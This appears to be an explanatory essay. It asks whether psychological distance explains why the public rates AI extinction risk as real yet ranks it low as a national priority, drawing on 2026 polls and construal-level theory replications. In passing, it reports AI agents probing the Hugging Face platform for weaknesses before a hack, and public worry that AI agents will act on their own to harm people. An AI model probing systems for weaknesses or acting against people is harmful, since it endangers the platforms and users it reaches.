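# Psychological distance and why future AI catastrophe ranks low among public concerns

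## What does it mean for a risk to feel distant?

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from one's own here and now, whether in time, place, social connection or likelihood. The idea comes from social psychology, and climate researchers have relied on it heavily. *Hand in Hand*, a study of how people in two countries respond to climate change, describes the common view that people do little about warming because it seems a distant threat. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed this explanation. Many people tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series for September 2026, only 1% of Americans named the advance of computers and technology, the category closest to AI, as the country's most important problem. This may be because an AI catastrophe feels too far off.

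An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparable and lasting loss of human control, caused by AI. If humans lost control, they would survive, but AI systems would control what happens to them and nobody could take that power back. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or a terrible year for employment would be serious but well short of a catastrophe.

Some harm from AI would be slow-onset, building up in small steps with no single event to mark its arrival. For example, a hospital might hand one more kind of decision to software each year, until none of its staff could do the work unaided. Experts do worry about gradual harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each picked their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24, and 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality, meaning the erosion of a shared picture of what is true. A catastrophe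 can also develop slowly, if people give up control a piece at a time.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most mental work. Survey researchers define it differently, so one questionnaire may describe a machine that outdoes people at every job and another a system that can do most office tasks. AGI is a level of ability, so someone can expect it within five years and still expect it to go well. But many catastrophe scenarios start from AGI, so when someone expects it affects how far off the danger seems.

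### Four kinds of distance

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman describe four ways an event can be distant from the self in the here and now: when it occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. A dental appointment tomorrow feels nearer than one in the spring. A burst water main on one's own street feels nearer than a flood on another continent, and a sister's diagnosis feels nearer than that of a colleague's cousin. A storm that forecasters consider 90% likely feels nearer than one they consider 5% likely. Psychologists call this distance based on likelihood hypothetical distance.

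All four kinds of distance are perceptions, so researchers measure them by asking people. In *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019), Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues asked Australians to mark on a slider when the impacts of climate change would occur, from "right now" to "in the very distant future". They also asked how much people agreed with statements such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon". That statement deliberately combines time with social connection, because people may expect climate change to affect others soon but themselves later.

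A risk can be near in one way and far in another. The table compares two risks as someone in late 2026 might see them.

| Dimension | An AI takeover in 2040 | Losing one's own job to AI next year |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Far: at least 13 years away | Near: months away |
| Place | Near in its effects, which would reach every home; far if one pictures it starting in a laboratory overseas | Near: one's own workplace |
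| Social connection | Near, since family and friends would be among the victims; far if one thinks only of "humanity" | Near: oneself and one's household |
| Likelihood | Far for anyone who doubts that it could happen | Near for an illustrator whose commissions are drying up; far for a plumber |

A plumber who thinks an AI takeover is quite possible would see it as closer than job loss in likelihood but further away in time. Which dimension matters most may also depend on the risk. *Psychological distance towards COVID-19* found that only geographical and hypothetical distance predicted people's attitudes.

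The dimensions affect one another. According to *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, people infer that anything far in one way is far in the others, so a date of 2040 might by itself make a takeover seem less likely. The same review also describes how additional distance feels smaller once an event is already distant in one way. If that holds for AI, moving the date from 2040 to 2030 would do little to make a takeover feel closer to someone who already finds the idea far-fetched.

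Likelihood fits awkwardly with the other dimensions of psychological distance. It is reasonable to discount a danger because it probably won't happen, as any insurer does, but discounting it because it will strike in another country or in ten years may be a mistake. If people rank AI catastrophe low because they have thought about it and put the chance at one in ten thousand, "psychological distance" is only another name for their estimate. It is a more interesting explanation when the danger feels unreal to people who tell pollsters it has a substantial chance of happening.

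### Belief, concern, salience and action

Discussions of public "worry" about AI tend to conflate four things: believing that a risk is real, being concerned about it, ranking it as a priority, and acting on it.

People can worry about a risk they think is unlikely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people rated statements about what AI will do within ten years. "Destroys humanity" scored −19.8% for expectation, where a negative figure means that people on average thought it unlikely, but +42.3% for perceived risk. These answers are consistent, because a small chance of something terrible can be worth worrying about. Concern, meaning how worried people say they are when a survey asks about a named risk, depends on both how likely the risk is and how bad it would be. Experts' concern can also differ from their severity ratings. In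 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity, though part of that gap may arise because only specialists in a given risk rated its severity.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities, especially when the interviewer offers no list. It is usually measured with Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that this question combines importance, which is how much a person cares about an issue, with problem status, which is how far things are from what that person wants. Respondents name the issue for which the product of the two is largest. Suppose a voter gives AI an importance of 8 and a problem status of 2, since nothing has yet gone badly wrong for her, and gives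 rent an importance of 5 and a problem status of 7. She answers "rent" because its product is 35 and AI's is 16, although she cares more about AI. Her answer can also change because rents have gone up or down, even if her view of AI has not changed. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, got very similar replies to both questions and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

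The standard wording has another feature that bears directly on distance. It restricts people to their own country and to today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned Americans in 2009 to one of four wordings and counted how many named global warming or the environment first:

| Wording of the question | Global warming or the environment | The economy or unemployment |
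|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 1% | 49% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing that nobody acts to stop it | 25% | 10% |

Many of these people named warming when the interviewers allowed them to name something far away, even though nobody had tried to make it feel closer. The experiment was about climate, and mentions of AI might not rise in the same way. Still, AI's tiny share in Gallup's series is weak evidence on its own that the public finds the danger remote.

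People can agree that a risk should be a priority without ranking it above other concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a public talk at Harvard on AI and extinction, 96% of the audience members who answered a survey agreed that the risk should be a global priority. They did not have to rank it above anything else, and they had chosen to attend the talk.

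Getting people to act is harder still. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* cites figures showing that about 72% of people in the United States and 85% worldwide believe the climate is changing, but many of them do nothing about it. Even direct experience may not lead people to act, as *Awareness of climate change's impacts and motivation to adapt are not enough* found among Puerto Rican farmers after Hurricane Maria. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured several of these outcomes in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any of the ten other approaches they tried. But it also seemed to lower the number of trees that participants earned by doing a dull number-checking task, possibly because it had already taken more of their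 time.

The distance explanation applies to people who accept that AI catastrophe could happen but rank it low among their concerns. It holds mainly that the risk is less salient to them because it feels distant, so they worry about it less and are less likely to act. The explanation isn't needed for people who think such a catastrophe is impossible, since their disbelief already accounts for the low ranking.

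### The explanation as a chain of claims

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the explanation to AI. They argue that the dangers of runaway AI are abstract and without precedent, so people cannot connect them to anything in their own lives, and that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children. (They also blame a reluctance to think about death and a poor grasp of exponential growth, neither of which is about distance.) Spelled out in full, the distance explanation has five parts:

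1. People see AI catastrophe as distant.
2. Distance makes them picture it abstractly.
3. Abstract risks arouse less concern.
4. Less concern means lower priority and less action.
5. Bringing the risk closer reverses this.

Each claim can be wrong on its own. The second is part of construal-level theory, which holds that people picture more distant things more abstractly and that this changes their judgements and choices. For example, someone might think "exercise regularly" when considering their long-term health, but "go for a run before work" when considering tomorrow. However, Wang and colleagues found no relation between distance and abstraction in any of their three studies of climate change.

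Distance could weaken concern about a risk even if abstraction plays no part, because it may dull feeling directly. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes an experiment in which people imagined unpleasant pictures moving away from them. They felt less bad, and their bodies reacted less.

Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found far more worry about AI's present risks than about a future catastrophe. This fits the third claim, but present harms such as misinformation are also better documented than extinction and seem more probable to most people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance. Wlezien's point that an issue's rank also depends on every other issue complicates the fourth claim.

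The fifth claim matters most to campaigners, and researchers can test it directly by randomly assigning people to a near or a far version of the same risk. If the near version raises concern, that still wouldn't show that the change in felt distance was the cause, because a vivid story might raise concern by informing or frightening people. If concern doesn't rise, the result is also ambiguous unless the researchers check that the near version made the danger feel closer.

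### How to read an effect size and a correlation

Experimenters often report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group scores higher than 50% of the comparison group when d is 0, about 58% when d is 0.2, and about 79% when d is 0.8.

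People can feel closer to a risk without changing their views on policy much. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write a story with an AI system about their own lives during an unfamiliar event, such as a cyberattack on satellites. Other people read an expert's account of the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated. The personal story made the satellite risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the expert's account and by 0.90 compared with the unrelated writing, so the same treatment can look modest or large depending on the comparison group. Policy attitudes also shifted, by 0.54 and 0.67. In the team's earlier experiment on cuts to science funding, closeness rose almost as much (0.36 and 0.80), but support for funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10. The 95% confidence interval around the last figure, the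 range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.05 to 0.24, so the experiment cannot rule out that the story had no effect on support compared with unrelated writing.

A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. A negative correlation means that one tends to fall as the other rises. At the Harvard event, people who already knew more about the subject tended to change their estimates of the danger less, with a correlation of −0.38, though there were plenty of exceptions. Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in survey research, accounts for 9% of the variation.

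Correlations also don't establish what causes what. In the surveys by Wang and colleagues, Australians who felt closer to climate change tended to do more about it. But when the researchers tried to make climate change feel closer in an experiment, people's environmental behaviour did not increase. Perhaps caring about the climate makes climate change feel closer.

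## How worried is the public, and how high does AI catastrophe rank?

The distance explanation assumes that people worry about AI catastrophe when a pollster raises it but rarely think of it otherwise. American polls from 2026 support both assumptions, but the size of the gap between prompted and unprompted concern depends heavily on the wording of the question.

### Concern about AI catastrophe in autumn 2026

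In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Several pollsters conducted surveys around the same time.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

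The 17% figure is hard to take at face value. Anyone who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity would presumably name it as the country's biggest problem, yet only 1% of Americans named technology when Gallup asked in September. Some of the 17% may have meant that AI will destroy humanity eventually, perhaps centuries from now. Others may have picked the strongest option to show that they dislike AI.

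Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

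Earlier in the year, pollsters had asked tougher questions and found lower numbers. In March, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
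|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| Public First, 13 to 15 September | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

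The surveys in this table asked different questions, so they don't show that worry nearly doubled between March and September. YouGov asked about a technology that "will" end the human race and didn't single out AI. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to be concerned about. The 27% in The Argument's survey is a belief about likelihood, so it isn't comparable with either. The polls do show that roughly a quarter of American voters think extinction from AI is likely, and that a large majority will express some concern if the question is mild enough.

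YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence of change because it compares concern about the same outcome in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

This is evidence against a simple version of the distance explanation. AI advanced greatly in those three years, and if that had made the danger feel closer to everyone, conservatives' concern should have risen too. Party loyalty may have kept it from rising, since President Trump has played down fears about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The divide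 was narrower in the Politico poll, where 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

### How AI ranks against other issues

Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In a telephone poll of 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July, under 0.5% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). The government and poor leadership drew 28%, immigration 12%, and the cost of living 11%. Between January and July, the technology category reached 1% only in April.

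That category is an imperfect measure of worry about AI. It could include complaints about smartphones, and Gallup may have counted answers like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But only 1% of people named unemployment or jobs in July, so even if they all meant AI, it would still have ranked near the bottom.

Slightly more people choose AI when it is on a list of issues. The polling firm Echelon Insights asks likely voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a fixed list. AI wasn't among the 15 options in its *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), but by the following summer the firm was offering 16 options, including AI, in surveys for the news outlet Puck. AI was the first choice of 1% of 1,012 voters in Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 2% of 1,004 in the *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026).

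| Poll (2026) | What people could answer | AI or technology | Environment or climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Anything, with several answers allowed | Under 0.5% | 1% |
| Puck, June | One issue from a list of 16 | 1% | 1% |
| Puck, July | One issue from a list of 16 | 2% | 2% |
| Puck, July | First and second choices combined | 4% | 6% |

Climate change does hardly any better than AI, despite decades of campaigning and a long record of measured warming. Its 1% in Gallup's survey includes pollution and every other environmental problem. A low score on the open question is therefore not evidence that people find AI uniquely remote, or even that they find a problem remote at all. Cancer and other diseases also drew under 0.5% in July, and no respondent mentioned school shootings, though few Americans would call either problem unreal.

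Other ways of ranking issues make AI look more important. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning polling firm, placed AI 29th of 39 issues in a January survey of 8,559 people, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, the firm's polling later put AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. However, those three issues together drew only about 2% in Gallup's July survey. The voters Gizmodo described saw AI largely as an economic threat. Concern about jobs and inequality could therefore move AI far up the rankings while catastrophe's rank stayed the same.

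Economic problems also dominate answers to other open questions. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and economic issues led the answers (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found a similar pattern across 107 countries and areas, where people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's biggest problem.

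### Why concern and ranking diverge

Asking about a named risk brings it to mind. Someone who hasn't thought about AI for a month can still truthfully say that the idea of it threatening human survival is concerning. To name AI in response to an open question, the same person has to think of it unaided, moments after picking up the phone. But this can't fully explain the gap. Echelon gave every respondent a list that included AI, and only 4% made it their first or second choice, which is well above Gallup's figure but far below 73%.

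People can also say they are concerned without giving anything up. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters wanted new regulations. Respondents didn't have to give up benefits such as cheaper groceries or a shorter wait for a doctor. Support falls when the question includes a sacrifice. When Public First had respondents choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue.

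Extinction ranks below more familiar harms even when people don't have to choose between them. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, all well above the 41% who worried about the end of the human race.

Ranking questions limit how many issues people name. Gallup's percentages for July add up to 133%, so people gave about 1.3 answers each, spread over nearly 50 categories. An issue that everybody considered the fifth most important would barely register. This is why, as Wlezien argued, an issue's share reflects its competitors as much as the issue itself. Between February and May, a war with Iran began and immigration's share fell from 20% to 8%. It is unlikely that more than half of the people who cared about immigration stopped caring in three months.

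Some of the gap could arise because different pollsters survey different people. The Argument's survey avoids that problem because it measured belief and priority in the same voters. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so without prioritising AI, only about 2% both think it likely and prioritise AI. So about 7% of those who think extinction is likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but they suggest that thinking AI will probably wipe out humanity makes a voter hardly more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the voters who do prioritise AI don't think extinction is likely, so they must have other reasons.

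The distance explanation is meant to account for the quarter of voters who accept the danger without prioritising it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, offered a version of it, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The figures are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with voters thinking that politicians can do nothing about AI, or answering "likely" without much thought.

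### Did the September warnings change anything?

The warnings from the people who build AI offer a natural test of whether the public ranked AI low because the danger seemed unreal. If so, the warnings should have made it seem more real, and both concern and salience might have risen. The best check would compare answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster just before and just after the warnings, but the available comparisons are looser.

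For concern, the closest match is a question that Quinnipiac asked in both March and September about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which the pollster described as little changed. Opinion had already been growing more negative before then. Quinnipiac's March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives. In a separate annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. The warnings don't seem to have sped up this trend. However, they were about extinction, and someone could take them very seriously without changing their mind about what AI will do to their daily life.

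Worry about extinction probably did rise over the longer run, but it is hard to say how much of the rise happened in September. YouGov (2025) had already found more Americans concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. YouGov's comparison with 2023 spans three years, so it can't isolate a few weeks. Its Economist poll did find concerns "rising quickly" shortly after the warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reported growing worry in Britain too. But on the day it covered the Politico poll, The Express Tribune also ran a story about OpenAI's AI agents probing the AI platform Hugging Face for weaknesses before a major hack. Anyone who became more worried that week may have been reacting to the hack rather than to the warnings.

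People may also have discounted the warnings because of who gave them. About half of the Politico poll's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make their products look powerful. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The evidence on salience is more consistent and shows little change. Mentions of technology rose from under 0.5% in Gallup's July survey to 1% in September. With samples of about 1,200, chance could easily produce a change that small, and technology had reached 1% in April without any such warnings. The September interviews may also have come too early. Gallup finished them by the middle of the month in 2024 and 2025, and if it did so again, many people answered before they had absorbed the warnings.

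Later polls don't have that problem, and familiar issues lead them. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports a survey from 2 to 5 October in which inflation, the top issue for four years, was more important to people than ever. At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. AI may have gained a few points lower down, but it didn't displace any of the leading issues.

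Answers to Gallup's open question can change quickly after an event. In February, under 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East. After the war with Iran began at the end of that month, the figure rose to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% to 4% by May. The September warnings produced no comparable change, although most Americans told pollsters they took the danger seriously.

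Jain expects an actual crisis to change this, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the court had done it. But the effect on priorities faded. In AP-NORC's *2026*, a survey of what Americans wanted their government to work on that year, 4% mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier.

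## Does distance make people think more abstractly?

According to construal-level theory, distance changes how people react to a risk by making them think about it more abstractly. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published the first experiments in 1998, set out the theory for distance in time in 2003, and had extended it to all four kinds of distance by 2010. Hundreds of experiments followed, and most seemed to support the theory. Then Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the basic test in 78 laboratories and found almost no effect.

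### Why distance should lead to abstraction

An abstract, or high-level, picture of an event keeps the few features that make the event what it is and drops the rest. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman distinguish central features from incidental ones by how much changing them would change the event's meaning. If someone plans to watch a film on television, changing the film would change the event's meaning a great deal, while changing the advertisements would hardly matter.

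Trope and Liberman trace the link between distance and abstraction to habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches. A guest invited to a wedding a year ahead knows that two friends are getting married, but doesn't yet know the hotel, the seating plan or the weather, and can put off most decisions until then. Repeated experiences like this teach people to picture distant events in outline. Trope and Liberman argue that people then overapply the habit, even when they know as much about a distant event as about a near one.

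This last step makes the theory a claim about distance itself. Without it, the theory would be only the undisputed claim that people think vaguely about things they know little about. The distinction matters for AI catastrophe because nobody knows the details of such an event, whether it is two years away or thirty.

Abstraction may also be useful for thinking about distant situations, because abstract terms don't depend on details that might not hold there. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) give an example in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*. The request "play some music" makes sense in almost any time and place, while "play a CD" works only where people own CDs.

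That reasoning applies to every kind of distance. A detail that is true of oneself, here and now, may not be true next year, in another country, for a stranger, or in a hypothetical situation. The theory therefore predicts that all four distances have similar effects on abstraction, though not necessarily equally large ones. For AI, this would mean that people picture a catastrophe more abstractly if they think it won't happen until 2040, and also if they think it probably won't happen at all.

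### From "how" to "why"

For most actions, the purpose determines how desirable the action is, and the means determine how feasible it is. Construal-level theory holds that desirability is more central, so it predicts that people will give desirability more weight when an action is distant and feasibility more weight when it is near. Someone might agree in January to give a talk in June because the subject matters to them, then regret it in May when they have slides to make and a train to book.

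Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this prediction in 2007 by varying likelihood. As Soderberg and colleagues recount, the researchers asked people how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns that were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead. Some campaigns offered something especially desirable, and others were especially easy to take part in. As the campaigns became less likely, people grew more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the easy ones.

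If the same thing happens with AI, people who see a catastrophe as distant probably think more about why it is worth preventing than about how to prevent it. They might strongly support preventing it without ever considering inspections, treaties or a letter to a legislator. That would fit the American polls in which large majorities want guardrails but few people make AI a priority, although many other explanations would fit those polls too.

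### Why distance need not lower concern

Economists and psychologists had long assumed that outcomes lose value as they move into the future, an effect called time discounting. They took the loss to be steep at first and then to level off, so that a month's delay matters a lot for a reward available now but hardly at all for one already ten years away. If people discount threats in the same way, they should mind a threat less the further off it is.

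Construal-level theory predicts that distance can make an event look better or worse, depending on whether its abstract description is more favourable than its details. Trope and Liberman propose that distance strengthens the value people attach to the abstract description and weakens the value they attach to the details. "Helping another person" sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night, so the act should seem more attractive when it is distant. Peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers should seem worse from a distance, because "cheating" sounds worse than the detailed description.

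AI catastrophe looks more like the cheating example. The abstract description, "the end of humanity", sounds about as bad as possible, whereas the concrete steps towards it might sound harmless, such as a company letting an AI system approve its own purchases. Taken literally, the theory could predict that distance makes the catastrophe seem worse. To explain indifference, the distance explanation must also assume that abstract descriptions arouse less feeling. Trope and Liberman discuss a related idea from other researchers, that emotional reactions fade faster with delay than unemotional judgements do, but they present it as a rival account of how time affects value.

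The evidence that distance strengthens moral judgements is mixed. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. In 2012 Gong and Medin found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but social distance had the effect Eyal, Liberman and Trope had reported.

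### The Behavior Identification Form and the early experiments

To test whether distance causes abstraction, researchers most often measure abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one of how a person does it and one of why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose.

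Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these items to 32 people in 1998. Half imagined doing the activities "tomorrow" and half "next year". Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, and the effect was large (d = 0.92). With so few people, the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66).

In 2006, Fujita and colleagues tested the effect of physical distance on 68 students at a university in New York. The students imagined having moved into a new apartment just outside either New York City (under 3 miles away) or Los Angeles (over 3,000 miles away). They then filled in the 13 items that suited the story. The Los Angeles group chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.03). When Calderon and colleagues obtained the original materials, they learned that the published article had described the task slightly wrongly, as helping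 a friend move.

Other experiments measured abstraction differently. Fujita's team also showed New York students a video and told them it came from either their own Manhattan campus or their university's campus in Florence. Students who thought it came from Florence described it in more abstract language. Wakslak and colleagues told people they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of later taking a test that involved identifying objects from fragments of pictures. Those who thought the test unlikely did better on the practice items, where it helps to see the whole instead of the parts.

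### What the combined evidence seemed to show

Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies of the effect of distance on abstraction. The average effect was 0.475 on a scale almost identical to d, with an interval from 0.405 to 0.545. As the theory predicts, they found no significant difference between the four kinds of distance. Independent laboratories found an average effect of 0.482, close to the 0.469 found by researchers who had trained with Trope or Liberman. Online studies found much weaker effects than studies in laboratories or classrooms.

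If researchers tend to publish successes and shelve failures, a meta-analysis like this will overestimate the average effect, because shelved results are hard to find. Soderberg and colleagues saw signs of this, since small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. They used a procedure called trim and fill, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back. It added 39 studies and lowered the average to 0.299. They thought this correction might go too far, since the studies' results could have differed for reasons other than missing studies, and noted that unreliable measures would have lowered the original estimate. They concluded that the effect was real.

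A stronger reason for doubt is that the experiments were small, with a median of 70 participants according to Calderon and colleagues. Even if the true effect were 0.475, an experiment of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so about half of the published tests should have found no significant effect. In a 2024 reanalysis of Soderberg's data, which Calderon and colleagues describe, Maier and colleagues found far more positive results than studies of this size should produce. After correcting for bias, they estimated that the average effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero.

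Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises their correction, which averages the results of several statistical models. It argues that the method can pull an estimate towards zero in two ways, through its starting assumptions about how large a real effect would be and by giving weight to models in which there is no effect. A result near zero is therefore poor evidence that the true effect is zero. The objection doesn't come from a defender of construal-level theory, since in 2022 the same website published *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, which predicted that a large replication then in preparation would find an effect below 0.2.

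Statistical corrections cannot recover unpublished studies. New experiments could avoid this problem if they were large enough to detect a small effect and were published whatever the results.

### The 78-laboratory replication

Calderon and colleagues ran their project as a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, then to its near or far version. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form.

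The experiment on time repeated the 1998 study, and the one on place repeated the 2006 study with local cities. Participants in Gothenburg, for example, imagined moving either just outside the city or just outside Kiruna, over 1,200 kilometres away. The team found no suitable original study for the other two distances, so it adapted the same designs. For social distance, participants imagined someone like or unlike themselves doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, aged 26, who shared several of her interests, or about Paul, aged 44, who shared none. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move house if he got a job, which he had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting.

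| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | Replication effect (d) and 95% interval | How much further away the far version felt (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Place | Near one's own city; near a remote city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social connection | A similar person; a dissimilar person | No original study | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
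| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | No original study | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance would not easily explain, and it was tiny. Out of 19 items, people who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions, and people who imagined next year chose 9.41. In the replication, the average person in the "next year" group would have scored higher than about 53% of the "tomorrow" group, compared with about 82% in the 1998 experiment.

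Even this small effect is fragile. About 17% of participants across the four experiments failed a check of whether they remembered their instructions. Excluding those who failed it from the time experiment left the estimate at 0.08, but its interval then just included zero. The effect also varied across the 19 items, with five showing a clear effect in the predicted direction and five showing a clear effect in the opposite direction.

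The experiments were large enough to detect a modest effect. Each had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11 and was almost certain to detect one of 0.2. The median earlier experiment would have had about a 5% chance of detecting the effect of time that the replication found. The results hardly varied between laboratories, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country, language or testing online made a difference.

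### Did people notice the distance?

A replication can fail because the far version doesn't feel far. To check for this, Calderon and colleagues showed each participant the near or far wording from one of the experiments they hadn't taken part in and asked how distant it felt. The differences were large for all four kinds of distance, as the last column of the table shows. People felt that next year was much further away than tomorrow, and that a 5% chance was much more remote than a 95% chance, but they didn't describe the distant activities much more abstractly.

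The check has a weakness, because it asked people directly about distance. Someone who reads "next year" and then answers 19 questions about household chores may give the date little thought, even if they would call it distant when asked. But Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that effects on abstraction were bigger in laboratories where the wording made a bigger difference to felt distance, as they should have been if weak wording were the problem.

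### The problem with how the answers sound

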